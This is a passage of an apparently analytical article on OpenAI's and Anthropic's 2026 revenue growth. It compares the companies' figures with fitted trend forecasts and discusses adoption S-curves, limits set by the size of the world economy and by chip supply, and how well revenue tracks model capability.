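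Growth was much stronger in October, when Anthropic's annualized revenue rose 14% to $81 billion. Epoch AI's tenfold trend gave about $70 billion for the end of that month, 14% below the reported figure, compared with 40% below in July. If Anthropic grows another 14% in each of the last two months of 2026, it will end the year at about $105 billion, close to the trend's $103 billion. The trend would then be accurate for the year as a whole despite having been badly wrong in the middle.

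OpenAI, by contrast, stayed close to its trend for most of the year and then fell below it. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that annualized revenue was roughly $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier. The 3.4-fold trend gives $50 billion for the end of September but $62 billion for the end of November. The pause could not have been predicted from the trend's R² of 0.99, and it came directly after a quarter in which revenue had grown by about 50%.

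OpenAI had expected to keep growing at close to the old rate. The November figure was about 20% below its internal target, which implies a target of around $62 billion, the same as the trend. In October, OpenAI reportedly expected at least $70 billion by the end of the year, compared with $68 billion on the trend. Its more cautious budget may prove more accurate. Growth of 2.2-fold from about $21 billion at the end of 2025 would produce $46 billion.

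Forlini, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the pause was at least partly due to customers' poor reception of GPT-6.2. But OpenAI released GPT-6.2 on November 17, only two weeks before the end of the two-month period, so its reception can't explain most of the pause.

Forecasts for the coming year based on the same accounts differ widely. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, measured eight growth rates from Anthropic's original filing, and even the slowest implied revenue of about $193 billion next year. Carrying the third quarter's slowdown forward gave $82 billion. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that its annualized revenue had already reached $81 billion, so the lower forecast would require growth to almost stop. Anthropic warns investors that its annualized revenue growth will slow, possibly sharply.

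### Why growth sped up before it slowed

Adding the two companies' revenues together removes the effect of customers switching between them. Their combined annualized revenue was $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. You and Bye calculate that it grew 3.1-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at a rate of 7.5-fold a year in 2026. They had expected growth to slow as the companies got bigger, and called the 2026 acceleration "simply astonishing".

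One proposed explanation is that AI products sometimes cross a threshold of usefulness, after which sales jump. Coding agents may have crossed it around the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Epoch AI's February fits could have included at most three months of data after that release. ChatGPT had a similar effect on OpenAI's sales earlier. OpenAI earned $28 million in 2022, the year it launched ChatGPT, and reached $1 billion in annualized revenue in 2023, but growth then slowed to threefold in 2024.

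On this account, the revenue curve is the sum of several S-curves, one for each kind of product. Growth slows as customers finish adopting one product and speeds up when another takes off. Future surges might come when agents can complete large projects or automate office work outside coding. Nobody knows how many more surges there will be or how far apart, so a curve fitted during one can't be used to predict when the next will come.

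You and Bye also distinguish progress, meaning better models, from diffusion, the spread of existing models to more users and uses. Diffusion usually slows after a few years. If each improvement in the models starts its own wave of adoption, revenue can keep growing quickly as long as the models improve. If frontier AI as a whole has only one wave, revenue growth will slow even if the models keep improving at the same pace.

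Anthropic's customer data fit either view. The number of customers paying at least $100,000 a year rose from more than 950 to more than 11,900 in the year to September 2026. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, put Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900%, meaning existing customers were spending around nine times as much as a year earlier. They may have spent more because the models could do more, or because more of their employees had started using them.

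Growth has since slowed. Combined revenue was around $131 billion at the end of October, with Anthropic at $81 billion and OpenAI at about $50 billion. That is 25% more than three months earlier, equivalent to growing 2.4-fold a year, which is slower than in 2024. The slowdown is consistent with a temporary surge from coding agents, but three months is a very short window, and Anthropic's growth had already picked up again in October.

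### When the curve would reach the size of the world economy

Revenue can't outgrow the economy indefinitely. The time that revenue *R* would take to reach the size of the world economy *W*, growing by a factor *g* each year, is

ln(W/R) / ln g years

Epoch AI describes $1 trillion as almost 1% of gross world product, so *W* is a little over $100 trillion. The table uses $110 trillion and starts from the August 2026 figure of $105 billion.

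| Growth a year | Years needed | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 10.0 | 2036 |
| 3-fold | 6.3 | Late 2032 |
| 4.7-fold (the rate in 2025) | 4.5 | Early 2031 |
| 7.5-fold (the rate to August 2026) | 3.5 | Early 2030 |

Anthropic's revenue alone would have reached $110 trillion in January 2028 if it had kept doubling every 1.8 months. If revenue triples each year, a 10% error in the size of the world economy shifts by only about a month the date when revenue would equal it.

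You and Bye also get about six years if revenue keeps tripling. They use the calculation to show that either growth will slow within six years or AI will have dramatically reshaped the economy, and they don't consider continued tripling a reasonable forecast. The comparison is also loose, because gross world product excludes goods and services that companies use up in making other products, including much of what AI companies sell.

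A limit this distant barely affects current data. Even on a logistic curve with a ceiling of $10 trillion, growth in August would have been only about 1% slower than on an exponential. A single S-curve for the whole industry could therefore explain the autumn slowdown only if its ceiling were very low, but an S-curve for coding agents alone might explain it.

The supply of chips, which also limits training runs, could slow revenue growth much sooner. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their share started at 20% and their compute quadrupled every year while the world's total tripled, they would use about 80% of that total within five years. After that, their revenue could grow faster than chip production only if they earned more from each chip.

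### What revenue reveals about capability

OpenAI's and Anthropic's customers now pay almost $11 billion a month, which is good evidence that they find the models useful. A company can raise a model's benchmark score by training it on similar tasks, but this raises revenue only if customers also notice an improvement. Revenue also reflects work that no benchmark includes.

A company's revenue growth is a poor guide to how fast its models are improving. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but OpenAI's revenue barely changed in October and November. Customers compare a model with its rivals, so a company can improve its models and still lose sales. Combining the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic only partly corrects for this, because other companies compete for the same customers. Forlini reports that Google's newest model, Neon, is also taking market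 share.

Prices affect revenue too. Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts lowered Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. Without them, and with the same usage, revenue would have grown 52% from the previous quarter instead of 47%. Some revenue also has little to do with new abilities, such as OpenAI's annualized advertising revenue, which recently rose from $2 billion to $3 billion, the latter about 6% of its total.

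These problems also affect forecasters such as the AI Futures Project, who use revenue as one input to their estimates of when AI will automate coding. To do this, they must relate revenue to AI ability, and that relationship can shift with prices, competition and the speed of adoption.

Revenue can also lag behind progress. You and Bye expect that revenue would almost certainly keep growing for a while if models stopped improving tomorrow, because more people and businesses would adopt the existing ones. If progress stopped in August 2027 with combined revenue above $300 billion a year, they think AI would still eventually become a trillion-dollar industry. Revenue could more than triple without any further improvement in the models.
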